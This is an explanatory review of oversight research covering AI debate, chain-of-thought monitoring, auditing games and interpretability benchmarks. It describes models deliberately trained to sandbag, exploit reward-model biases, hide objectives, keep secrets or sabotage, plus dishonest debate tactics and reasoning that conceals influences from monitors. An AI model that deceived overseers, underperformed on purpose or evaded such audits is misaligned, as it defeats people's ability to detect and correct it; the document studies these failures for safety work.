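Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. It works only if lies are easier to refute than to tell. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates debate with an AI that submits a long piece of code. A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first cites a library's documentation, and the second answers that the program uses a different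 version of the library. The judge can settle this by checking the version, without understanding the rest of the code.

### Two null results with human readers

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested a minimal version of debate with human writers. Each question was about a story of roughly 5,000 words and had one right and one wrong answer. For each answer, a writer produced a short argument and picked up to three quotes from the story. Judges then had 90 seconds with the story. Some also saw the quotes, and some saw both the quotes and the arguments.

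The quotes helped, but adding the arguments didn't. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments or given up on them. The researchers suggested that debate might need several turns, because the writers in their study had never responded to each other.

They tested this suggestion themselves in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Professional writers added a counter-argument to each argument, and 16 selected judges had up to five minutes per judgment.

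| What the judges saw | Correct, one turn | Correct, two turns |
|---|---|---|
| Story only | 68.0% | – |
| Story and quotes | 73.3% | 74.8% |
| Story, quotes and arguments | 71.7% | 72.2% |

The one-turn figures cover about half of the questions, those whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. In the two-turn study, judges could also abstain, and did about 7% of the time. When the researchers rewarded judges for abstaining if they were less than 75% sure, judges who saw both rounds of arguments gave 4.9 correct answers for every wrong one, the same as judges who saw only quotes.

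### Flaws that neither debater can find

Two years earlier, Barnes and Christiano, both proponents of debate, had found a different problem. Their *Debate update* described experiments in which people debated tricky physics questions. Changes to the rules had stopped several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous claim and choose its meaning later, so Barnes and Christiano let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued. But they had no fix for a problem they called obfuscated arguments.

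Their simplest example is a number too large to factor in practice. A quick mathematical test can still show that it has factors, and the honest debater cites this test. The dishonest debater says the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but the honest one can't say which without factoring the number. If the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater can split each range again.

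If an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the mistake. Otherwise, the argument looks to the judge just like a sound one. The honest debater can only say that there is probably a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think the factoring example would be a problem in practice, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no easy way to tell these from honest ones. They concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough for someone to find a single flaw in it, or robust enough that a few flaws don't undermine its conclusion.

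### Judges who can't see the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, returned to the reading questions and got a positive result. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. Unlike Parrish's judges, theirs saw only the passages of the story that debaters quoted. Judges could also question the debaters and continue for as many rounds as they liked, though extra rounds slightly lowered their score.

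The baseline was consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is right half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same baseline in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, but had language models do all the debating. A tool marked which of the debaters' quotes were genuine.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
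|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | – |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI | 76% | 54% | 48% |

These results don't contradict the earlier ones. Parrish's judges could skim the story, so the arguments could help only by adding to what the judges could learn on their own. A judge who can't see the story should benefit from almost any honest information about it. Michael and colleagues also say that the accuracies aren't comparable.

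Michael and colleagues offered three possible reasons for their better result: longer debates, questions from the judge, and a larger gap in knowledge between judge and debaters. Later experiments cast doubt on the first two. Khan and colleagues found identical accuracy whether or not human judges could interact with the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found no significant difference between one round and three. But these debates had a fixed length, whereas Michael's debaters always had to expect another round, which may have discouraged lying. Still, the gap in knowledge now looks like the most important change, and it made the judges more dependent on the debaters.

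The new set-up is closest to a "repair on known data", because Michael and colleagues changed the procedure and reported better scores on the same questions. But they also forecast that more skilled debaters would make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which a better debater would do less often. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a better liar would hide that evidence more successfully.

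Khan and colleagues published a check three months later. They made models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and having another model choose the most convincing. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. The verdict for these reading questions is "forecast passed". Samuel Bowman was on both teams, so the check wasn't fully independent.

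This is good evidence for debate because a sceptic would have expected persuasive liars to gain at least as much as persuasive truth-tellers. The result may not apply to models that lie well. Developers had trained these models to be honest, and Michael's judges did better when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), but dishonest human consultants fooled them 40% of the time. Khan and colleagues also warn that without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

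### Debate against the judge's own answer

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, since half the consultants argue for a false answer. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind added a harder baseline, in which the judge answers alone. They used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges.

Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. On reading tasks with a hidden article, it also beat the judge's own answer for all but the weakest judge, but giving the judge the article worked better still. On text tasks with no hidden article, the results were mixed:

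- GPT-3.5 did better with debate (*p* = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.1).
- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, also did better alone.

The two middle-strength judges are the most relevant, because they were weaker than the debaters but could still follow them. Their gains were small or absent. Stronger debaters raised judges' accuracy, but less than in Khan's study. Michael's forecast about skill therefore has weaker support outside reading comprehension.

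Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic about debate for two reasons. They had tested it only as a way to answer questions, whereas its main purpose is to train models. They also suspected that their judges were more practised at answering questions than at judging debates, and that some limited training "may" let debate beat direct answers. They did not specify a task, an amount of training or a margin, so this part of the reply is "reinterpretation only".

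One of their results is more encouraging for training. When the stronger model argued for the answer it believed and that answer was wrong, judges noticed much more often in a debate than in a consultancy. But when the model was right, judges were somewhat less accurate in a debate.

Results from newer AI judges are still inconclusive. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounts for what judges believed before the debate, so it doesn't credit debate with knowledge they already had. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that could be chance (*p* = 0.068). In most settings, AI judges did not show gains comparable to people's.

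In tests on code and logic, *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that most of the benefit of debate came from the critic's first message. Removing the rebuttals left the judge's score essentially unchanged, so much of the benefit may not require a debate. The paper recommends first checking whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. None of these experiments tests obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that nobody can find. Michael and colleagues didn't see many, but their debates were about short stories, which give a debater few places to hide such a flaw.

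### A theoretical repair for obfuscated arguments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. A prover splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator says how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. The process repeats on that subclaim until it reaches one that a human can judge directly. The prover earns points for correctly identifying errors in the estimates, and the estimator loses the same number.

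Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false while remaining certain that one of them is. If the prover picks a true subclaim, the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, the error shrinks to at most 0.01, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw from both sides.

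The repair has a price. If an estimator can win just by being unsure about many steps, a true argument that depends on all of them may lose too. The proof therefore assumes that the honest prover can find a stable argument. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most this probability of being wrong:

ρ × ε

For example, suppose a drug appears to work in two thirds of studies. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is overturned is at most 20%, even if errors tend to occur together. A proof that needs all of its 20 steps has a ρ of 20, so if each step has a 5% chance of error, the proof could be certain to contain an error.

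Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about a debate with *d* levels. An honest prover who knows the answers and has a stable argument can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1). Against any prover, some estimator can hold the average payoff to

(share of correct answers) ÷ ρ^(*d*+1) + η

The estimator's computation grows in proportion to 1/η² as η shrinks. A prover who always lies gets at most η, so training can reward honesty only if η is below the honest payoff. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, that payoff is 1/256, so 1/η² must exceed 65,536. With a ρ of 20, 1/η² must exceed 25 billion. The computation also rises steeply with the number of subclaims per level, so the prover can use only a few subclaims at a time.

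Stability matters for usefulness rather than safety, because without a stable argument the protocol tends to reject even a true claim. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the researchers found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same class of problems and notes that the guarantees of prover-estimator debate hold only on average over questions.

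Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the researchers' own work, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's mind about obfuscated arguments. Barnes wrote that the protocol didn't solve the examples in the 2020 post. Brown-Cohen and Irving accept that they haven't shown that most questions have stable arguments. They prove that such arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence, but a judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent.

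The theorem becomes a forecast about real models when someone claims that training will reach the honest outcome. To test this, researchers could train a prover and an estimator on questions with known answers, including some that encourage obfuscation. If the claim is right, the prover should learn to answer correctly when stable arguments exist, and get very little reward when it obfuscates. Jacob Pfau suggested a way to find out how often stable arguments exist. Debaters would see a textbook proof that the judge can't see, and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could describe a different but valid proof, so the honest one would need several independent pieces of evidence about which proof the book contains.

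Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, ran what they call the first full trial. They trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the same kind of reading questions, with larger models standing in for the human judge. They report that training consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. Instead, the models settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models learn from gradual updates, not just to the size of the model.

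Their trial can't separate these explanations. The theorem assumes a prover that can answer its own subclaims, which is hard for such a small model when the stories run to thousands of words. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to match the stand-in judge's labels, whereas the theory rewards it only for the prover's losses. The verdict on the forecast is "check inconclusive", but the failure shows that implementing the protocol is harder than the proof might suggest.

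### Reasoning that leaves out what mattered

Reading a model's reasoning helps with oversight only if the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Researchers call reasoning unfaithful when it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

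Models can also give unfaithful reasoning when no hint has been planted in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for this on standard questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each with a different argument. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind replied in 2025 that such results provide little evidence about tasks a model can't do without written reasoning. The evaluation group METR also argued that year that unfaithful reasoning can still be highly informative. If a hint is "The answer is C", a model can use it without writing anything down. But suppose the hint gives the answer's position in the list as the remainder when 4,817 × 263 is divided by 4. The product is 1,266,871 and the remainder is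 3, so the answer is again C. A model that can't do this multiplication internally has to write out the steps, and anyone reading them can see that it used the hint.

The reply could be a scope restriction, since it accepts the results but limits them to easy tasks. But it also contains a forecast that when a task is hard enough to require written reasoning, a monitor that reads the reasoning should detect what the model is doing. If the monitor often missed it, that would be evidence against the reply.

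This is a fair test only if researchers establish that the written reasoning is necessary before they see whether the monitor succeeds. Otherwise, a defender could explain every failure by saying that the model hadn't needed to write anything. Researchers could check this by running the model with and without written reasoning. If it uses the hint correctly 90% of the time with reasoning but only 25% of the time without it, which is chance for four options, then it needs the reasoning to use the hint.

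A monitor can also fail when the reasoning is mostly faithful, because a model can describe its steps accurately but leave out a key factor. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can tell from the reasoning what the model is doing. That work found that monitorability varied sharply between model families.

Emmons and colleagues found that harder tasks did make models reveal their reasoning, and that models could hide their intentions only with substantial help. These results came with the reply, so they don't count as a later check. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that monitoring sometimes failed even when the task required written reasoning, which was the condition that was supposed to make it work. This refutes the strong claim that necessary reasoning always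 exposes a model's intentions. Emmons and colleagues had not claimed that monitoring was infallible, so the verdict on their more modest forecast is "check inconclusive". Settling it would require comparing failure rates on tasks that do and don't require written reasoning, using the same models. Researchers would also have to repeat the test as models improve, because a newer model may be able to do the multiplication without writing it down.

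## Auditing games as tests of a reply

A common defence of interpretability is that it helps people find problems they didn't know to look for. This is hard to check on an ordinary model, because nobody has a list of its problems. If an investigator finds nothing, the tool may have failed or the model may have been fine. In an auditing game, the organisers plant a problem in a model and keep it secret from the investigators.

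### How a game works

In an auditing game, the organisers train a model to have some property, such as a slant towards one country's interests. They check that the model behaves this way, so that there is something to find, and that it doesn't admit it when asked, so that the game isn't too easy. Investigators then get the model for a limited time. Some can only chat with it, while others can also read its activations or search its training data. They write down what they think the property is, and someone who knows the answer scores them.

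Because the answer in an auditing game is known, a vague claim can be restated as one that can fail. For example, "interpretability helps to find hidden problems" becomes "investigators with a sparse autoencoder will name the planted property more often than investigators who can only chat with the model". If 40 out of 100 investigators in each group name the property, the claim looks wrong for that model, and its defenders can't reply that there was nothing to find.

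The rules also have to stop investigators from winning by suspecting everything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with five models, some of which did badly on purpose in tests of their abilities. To prove that such a model was holding back, the organisers had to show that it scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when the prompt contained a password. The other models were decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that didn't affect their scores.

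The auditing team had 160 person-hours, then another 80 in a second phase when it could train the models. To win outright, it had to be at least 90% confident about every model that was holding back and at most 50% confident about every decoy, and a referee had to find its evidence clear enough. The team lost, although linear probes were more promising than reading transcripts. The decoys' habits set off false alarms in the probes. Sparse autoencoders also showed some promise when the researchers tried them after the game, but Taylor and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that the team could have won, because by then everyone knew the answers.

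### The hidden objective of March 2025

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models have biases, and the researchers trained their language model to exploit those biases for high scores. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where chocolate didn't belong.

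Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe how to build such a model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on made-up documents about 52 biases, then rewarded it for exploiting most of them. They held a few back to test whether the model had learned the general aim or only a list of habits, and it exploited those too. Finally, they trained it to hide its objective. One bias helped, since reward models supposedly gave very low scores to answers that admitted being influenced by flaws in training.

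Four teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. They used several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, and inspecting the active latents helped reveal the objective. But Anthropic had trained its autoencoder on the documents about the biases, an advantage that an outside auditor would rarely have. The sample is also very small. If each team had the same chance of success, three successes out of four would be compatible with a chance anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

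The paper also tested semantic search, a simpler tool that searches the training data by meaning instead of exact wording, and it proved to be a good baseline. In the exchange about Google DeepMind's harmful-request test, Marks said that results like this had changed his mind. He distinguished two conclusions one could draw from a strong baseline: that the autoencoder's success was less impressive than it had seemed, and that interpretability of any kind beats simpler methods less often than people had thought. He drew almost entirely the second conclusion from semantic search, because it showed that training data was easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised.

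This is a concession, and it contains no forecast. It means the game is weak evidence that auditors who have the training data need sparse autoencoders. Auditors without the data can't use semantic search, so for them sparse autoencoders have to be compared with questioning the model. In the original game, one way of questioning the model was to have it complete a passage about "the assistant" in the third person, and about 11% of the completions revealed something about the biases. In the replication almost none did, so two models built to the same plan can differ in how much questioning reveals about them.

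Sheshadri and colleagues also found a latent that was active when their model exploited a bias, using an ordinary autoencoder that was not trained on the documents. In the original Llama model, the same latent responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry. They did not run an auditing game, and say they don't know whether finding the latent would have helped an auditor.

### Models that keep a secret

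Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a secret word such as "gold", another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and a third answered as if it knew the user's gender. To check that the models had learned their secrets, the researchers gave them tasks that required them, such as choosing the right answer for a woman. The models did about as well as ordinary models given the secret in their prompt.

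The auditor was a smaller language model that saw one exchange and, in some trials, the output of a tool. When the prompts asked for the secret directly, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens improved its guesses about the instruction and the gender. Prefilling, where the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue, did better. It and a similar trick, in which the model writes the user's next message, succeeded more than 90% of the time on the same two secrets. Almost none of the methods worked on the secret word.

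With ordinary prompts, the interpretability tools helped in most settings. The same tools gave almost no help when applied to the model before it was trained to keep the secret, so the extra information came from the planted secret. This is good evidence that autoencoders can reveal hidden information, but they weren't the best way to find it. Cywiński and colleagues also point out that a person could probably uncover these secrets in a longer conversation.

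### Automated auditors and AuditBench

Researchers can run an AI agent on the same game many times with a tool and many times without it, because the agent starts afresh each time. People can play a game only once, since they then know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent won the March 2025 game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. Anthropic had developed the agent on this same game, so the rates may be lower on a new one.

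Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Models in each half then received either weaker or stronger training against confessing. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time.

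| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best set-ups, another model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. Without these prompts, the same three techniques did no better than chat. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

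Other interpretability tools sometimes helped. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, the five interpretability tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Without honesty steering, the other four averaged about 51%. But text completion with generated prompts reached 86.6% on those models. On models with the stronger concealment training, the interpretability tools averaged 3 to 4 points worse than chat alone.

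The strongest evidence for sparse autoencoders came from a model that argued against AI regulation. The agent found this behavior once in 16 attempts by chatting with the model and eight times with an autoencoder, whose latents pointed to AI governance. It found the behavior 15 times by prefilling with generated prompts. The model was one of 12 the researchers had used to develop their tools, so the result may overstate how well the autoencoder works.

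Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. One model hid a habit of writing code that stored the answers to a problem's tests instead of solving the problem. The autoencoder showed latents about the input and output formats of programming problems, yet the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Other tools distracted the agent. For example, steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

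A defender could reply that a better investigator would have used the autoencoder properly. Haiku is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how they package a tool may matter less as agents improve. Someone could turn this reply into a forecast by predicting how many points an autoencoder will add for a stronger agent on models that nobody has used for tuning, and then testing the prediction.

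### How the planting affects the result

Planted behaviours can be unusually easy to find. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two kinds of secret-keeping model almost entirely on examples related to the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made interpretability tools look unrealistically good at finding the secret word. For the later version, they added ten times as many unrelated conversations as examples containing the secret.

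In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Interpretability tools still found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others.

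No training method consistently hid quirks best, but two changes often made them harder to detect. One was including the quirk in the model's original training data instead of adding it afterwards. The other was training a new model on conversations written by a model that already had the quirk, which usually made it much harder to find. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results. The models had only about a billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

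*How to train your model organism* (2026) also found that measures of a planted behaviour's realism correlated with how well audits worked. It warns that people could tune models to score well on these measures without making the behaviour more realistic.

The choice of model can also favour questioning. AuditBench's text-completion tool did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, perhaps because completing text resembles that training. A real problem might not come from such documents, so the advantage of 58.0% over 35.5% may not hold for it either.

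### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools on behaviours that had arisen naturally. For instance, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's function took two inputs called "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the names were evidently misleading it.

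They collected more than a thousand such edits for Gemma. Half changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and half by no more than 15. Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and predicted whether the edit would matter, either without help or with one of three tools:

- a sparse autoencoder
- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations
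- a natural language autoencoder, in which one model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description

None of the tools helped. In every setting the researchers tried on Gemma, the change in AUROC was between −0.012 and +0.004, and could have been chance. Two other AI predictors gave broadly the same result. The researchers also ran Claude Fable 5 overnight to improve how Opus used the tools, so poor tool use is a less likely explanation here than in AuditBench.

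All three tools had done well in earlier games. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a game with a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Auditors using the method won 12–15% of the time, four to five times as often as the baselines, according to Dubach (2026) in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. A planted secret often shows up as a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation, such as "gold" in a chat that never mentions it. In the coding example, the cause was already in the prompt, where Opus could read it. Opus had to determine whether the names caused the mistake, and the tools hardly ever showed that. The natural language autoencoder explicitly linked cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

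The test also has limits. It excluded steering and patching, because changing the model's activations comes close to running the experiment Opus was supposed to predict. Nobody knows how well a perfect tool would score. These behaviours all had causes that someone could find by editing a prompt, whereas people most want interpretability for cases where editing prompts doesn't reveal the cause.

### Which replies the games have checked

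The hidden-objective game can't be used to test the Google DeepMind team's hope that sparse autoencoders would help people explore mysterious behaviour, because the team already knew the game's result. Nanda told Marks that the game was part of the reason for his interest in debugging tasks. In later tests, autoencoders helped auditors with the secret-keeping models, added little in AuditBench, and made no difference on natural behaviours. The team didn't say which task or what margin would count, so the verdict is "check inconclusive". A forecast that autoencoders would beat well-designed prompting at finding hidden behaviours would have been wrong in both sets of games.

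AuditBench also counts somewhat against Peng and colleagues' argument that autoencoders are for discovery, because the agent didn't know which behaviour to look for and still did better with prompting than with autoencoders. But Peng and colleagues were mainly discussing how to find patterns in datasets, which is a different task.

Some defenders say that a tool needn't be reliable if it suggests ideas for people to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had supplied such an idea. In one case, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The researchers gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour in each case and asked for five possible causes. In every case, both models' first three guesses included the published cause in at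 least 60% of attempts.

This weakens the defence, although there were only four cases and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers. One case was the finding that models plan their rhymes ahead. Anthropic had already published it in 2025, so the newer Claude model may have been trained on text about it. Choosing the right idea from a list is also easier if a tool gives some reason to prefer it, and the prediction test looked for such a reason and found none.

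Marks, one of the best-known defenders of interpretability, supervised that study, which produced a strong negative result about the field. But his main argument for interpretability is still untested. In the 2025 exchange, he attributed only about 35% of its expected value to discovering unexpected problems. He expected most of the value to come from fixing known problems that can't be fixed with data, as SHIFT tries to do. An auditing game doesn't measure this, because it ends when someone names the problem.

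### Audits before a release

Anthropic now uses interpretability when it audits models before release. Anthropic (2026) used natural language autoencoders in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. It also used sparse autoencoders and compared contrasting prompts to narrow down the relevant latents, but says that studying whole transcripts this way "continues to be unwieldy". Even a short transcript can produce thousands of active latents, many of them about syntax.

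In these audits nobody knows the right answer. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic used such tools in its reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 to look for things the models hadn't put into words, such as a suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic mostly hedged about how far to trust the results. A finding is more convincing when people can confirm it another way. For example, if a tool suggests that faulty training data made a model answer in Russian, they can check the data.

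An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden problem, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 87% of such problems, roughly the best rate any tool achieved on one type of AuditBench model, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1.4%. If it catches only 22%, the average on the hardest type, the chance is still about 8%.

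Developers can estimate the catch rate by running their audit on models with planted problems. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's own methods in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, so the result doesn't show the catch rate for models that do.

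## Shared benchmarks and how to write a reply that can be checked

Defenders often say that the next version of a method will do better. To check this, researchers need to test the new version on the tasks the old one failed, with the same scoring. Benchmarks can make this possible, and some that researchers now run on sparse autoencoders began as negative results.

### A failed unlearning experiment becomes a test

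Unlearning means removing some of a model's knowledge without damaging the rest. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove dangerous biology from two small Gemma models. They took 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity and, to rule out lucky guesses, kept only those the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 questions for the older model.

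Setting a biology latent to zero had almost no effect, but forcing it to a negative value whenever it became active could change the model's answer. For example, one latent responded to text about natural selection. Forcing it to about −20 switched the model from the right answer to a wrong one on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, with more than 99% confidence in each answer.

Forcing 10 to 20 latents at once removed a substantial share of the knowledge. RMU, an existing method that retrains some of the model's weights, removed about as much and did less damage to answers on unrelated subjects such as US history. The autoencoders' one advantage was that they seemed to interfere less with the model's predictions of ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the autoencoders or the way of using them needed to change substantially.

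All three then helped turn the experiment into one of the eight tests in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). For each autoencoder, the test runs 16 combinations of settings and keeps those that leave accuracy on unrelated questions above 99%. The result is the lowest accuracy on the biology questions among the combinations kept. Suppose one combination cuts biology accuracy to 40% but unrelated accuracy to 97%, and another gives 70% and 99.5%. The first is excluded because its unrelated accuracy is below 99%, so the result is 70%.

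Smith and colleagues cited this as an example of a failed project that can give the field a way to measure progress. But the score compares autoencoders only with each other, so a better score doesn't overturn the original finding unless someone also runs RMU. The same applies to later work on the task, such as *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026).

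### SAEBench and its audit

The SAEBench team trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. Researchers had mostly judged new designs by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, but this didn't reliably predict rankings on the other tests. At the usual sparsity levels, Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed activations less accurately than some rivals but came first on five of the eight tests. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and labels but made most designs worse at keeping concepts separate.

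Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited most of the tests, although he had helped to build SAEBench himself.

| Test | What a good score is supposed to mean | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model predicts text well from the autoencoder's copy | Not a target of the audit |
| Automated interpretability | A label predicts where its latent is active | Little noise, but can't separate similar autoencoders |
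| Sparse probing | A few latents are enough to detect a known concept | Tracks quality fairly well |
| Absorption | A latent for "mammal" doesn't go silent on "pig" | Not audited |
| RAVEL | Changing latents alters one fact about a city and leaves others alone | Overall score fairly reliable, one component noisy |
| Unlearning | Latents can remove knowledge with few side effects | Not audited |
| Spurious correlation removal | Zeroing latents removes a classifier's bias, as in SHIFT | Failed |
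| Targeted probe perturbation | Zeroing the latents for one category harms only that category's probe | Failed |

To test validity, Chanin used artificial activations built from known directions. On spurious correlation removal, a perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. Scores for targeted probe perturbation fell as training went on, as if training made autoencoders worse. With 50 latents, the average score on targeted probe perturbation was 0.094, and two autoencoders' scores had to differ by 0.083 to be reliably distinguishable from a single run of each.

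The most reliable test was added later and is based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, so a second negative result is now used as a regular test. With five latents, it could reliably detect a difference as small as 0.008, but variants of one design were still hard to tell apart.

SAEBench partly supports defenders of sparse autoencoders. Latents had much better labels than individual neurons did, and design changes affected the results. But two of Matryoshka's five wins came from the tests that failed the audit. The results also count against the assumption that better reconstruction makes autoencoders more useful. Sparse probing scores varied little with dictionary size, which doesn't support the forecast by Kantamneni and Engels that larger dictionaries would make sparse probes more powerful.

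### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing different kinds of interpretability methods. The organisers keep some of the test data private and score entries on it themselves.

In one part, methods look for a circuit, the set of components and connections that a model relies on for a task. The organisers replace the activations outside the circuit with activations from a different prompt and measure the logit gap *m* between the right answer and the answer to that other prompt:

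faithfulness = (*m* of the circuit − *m* with everything replaced) ÷ (*m* of the full model − *m* with everything replaced)

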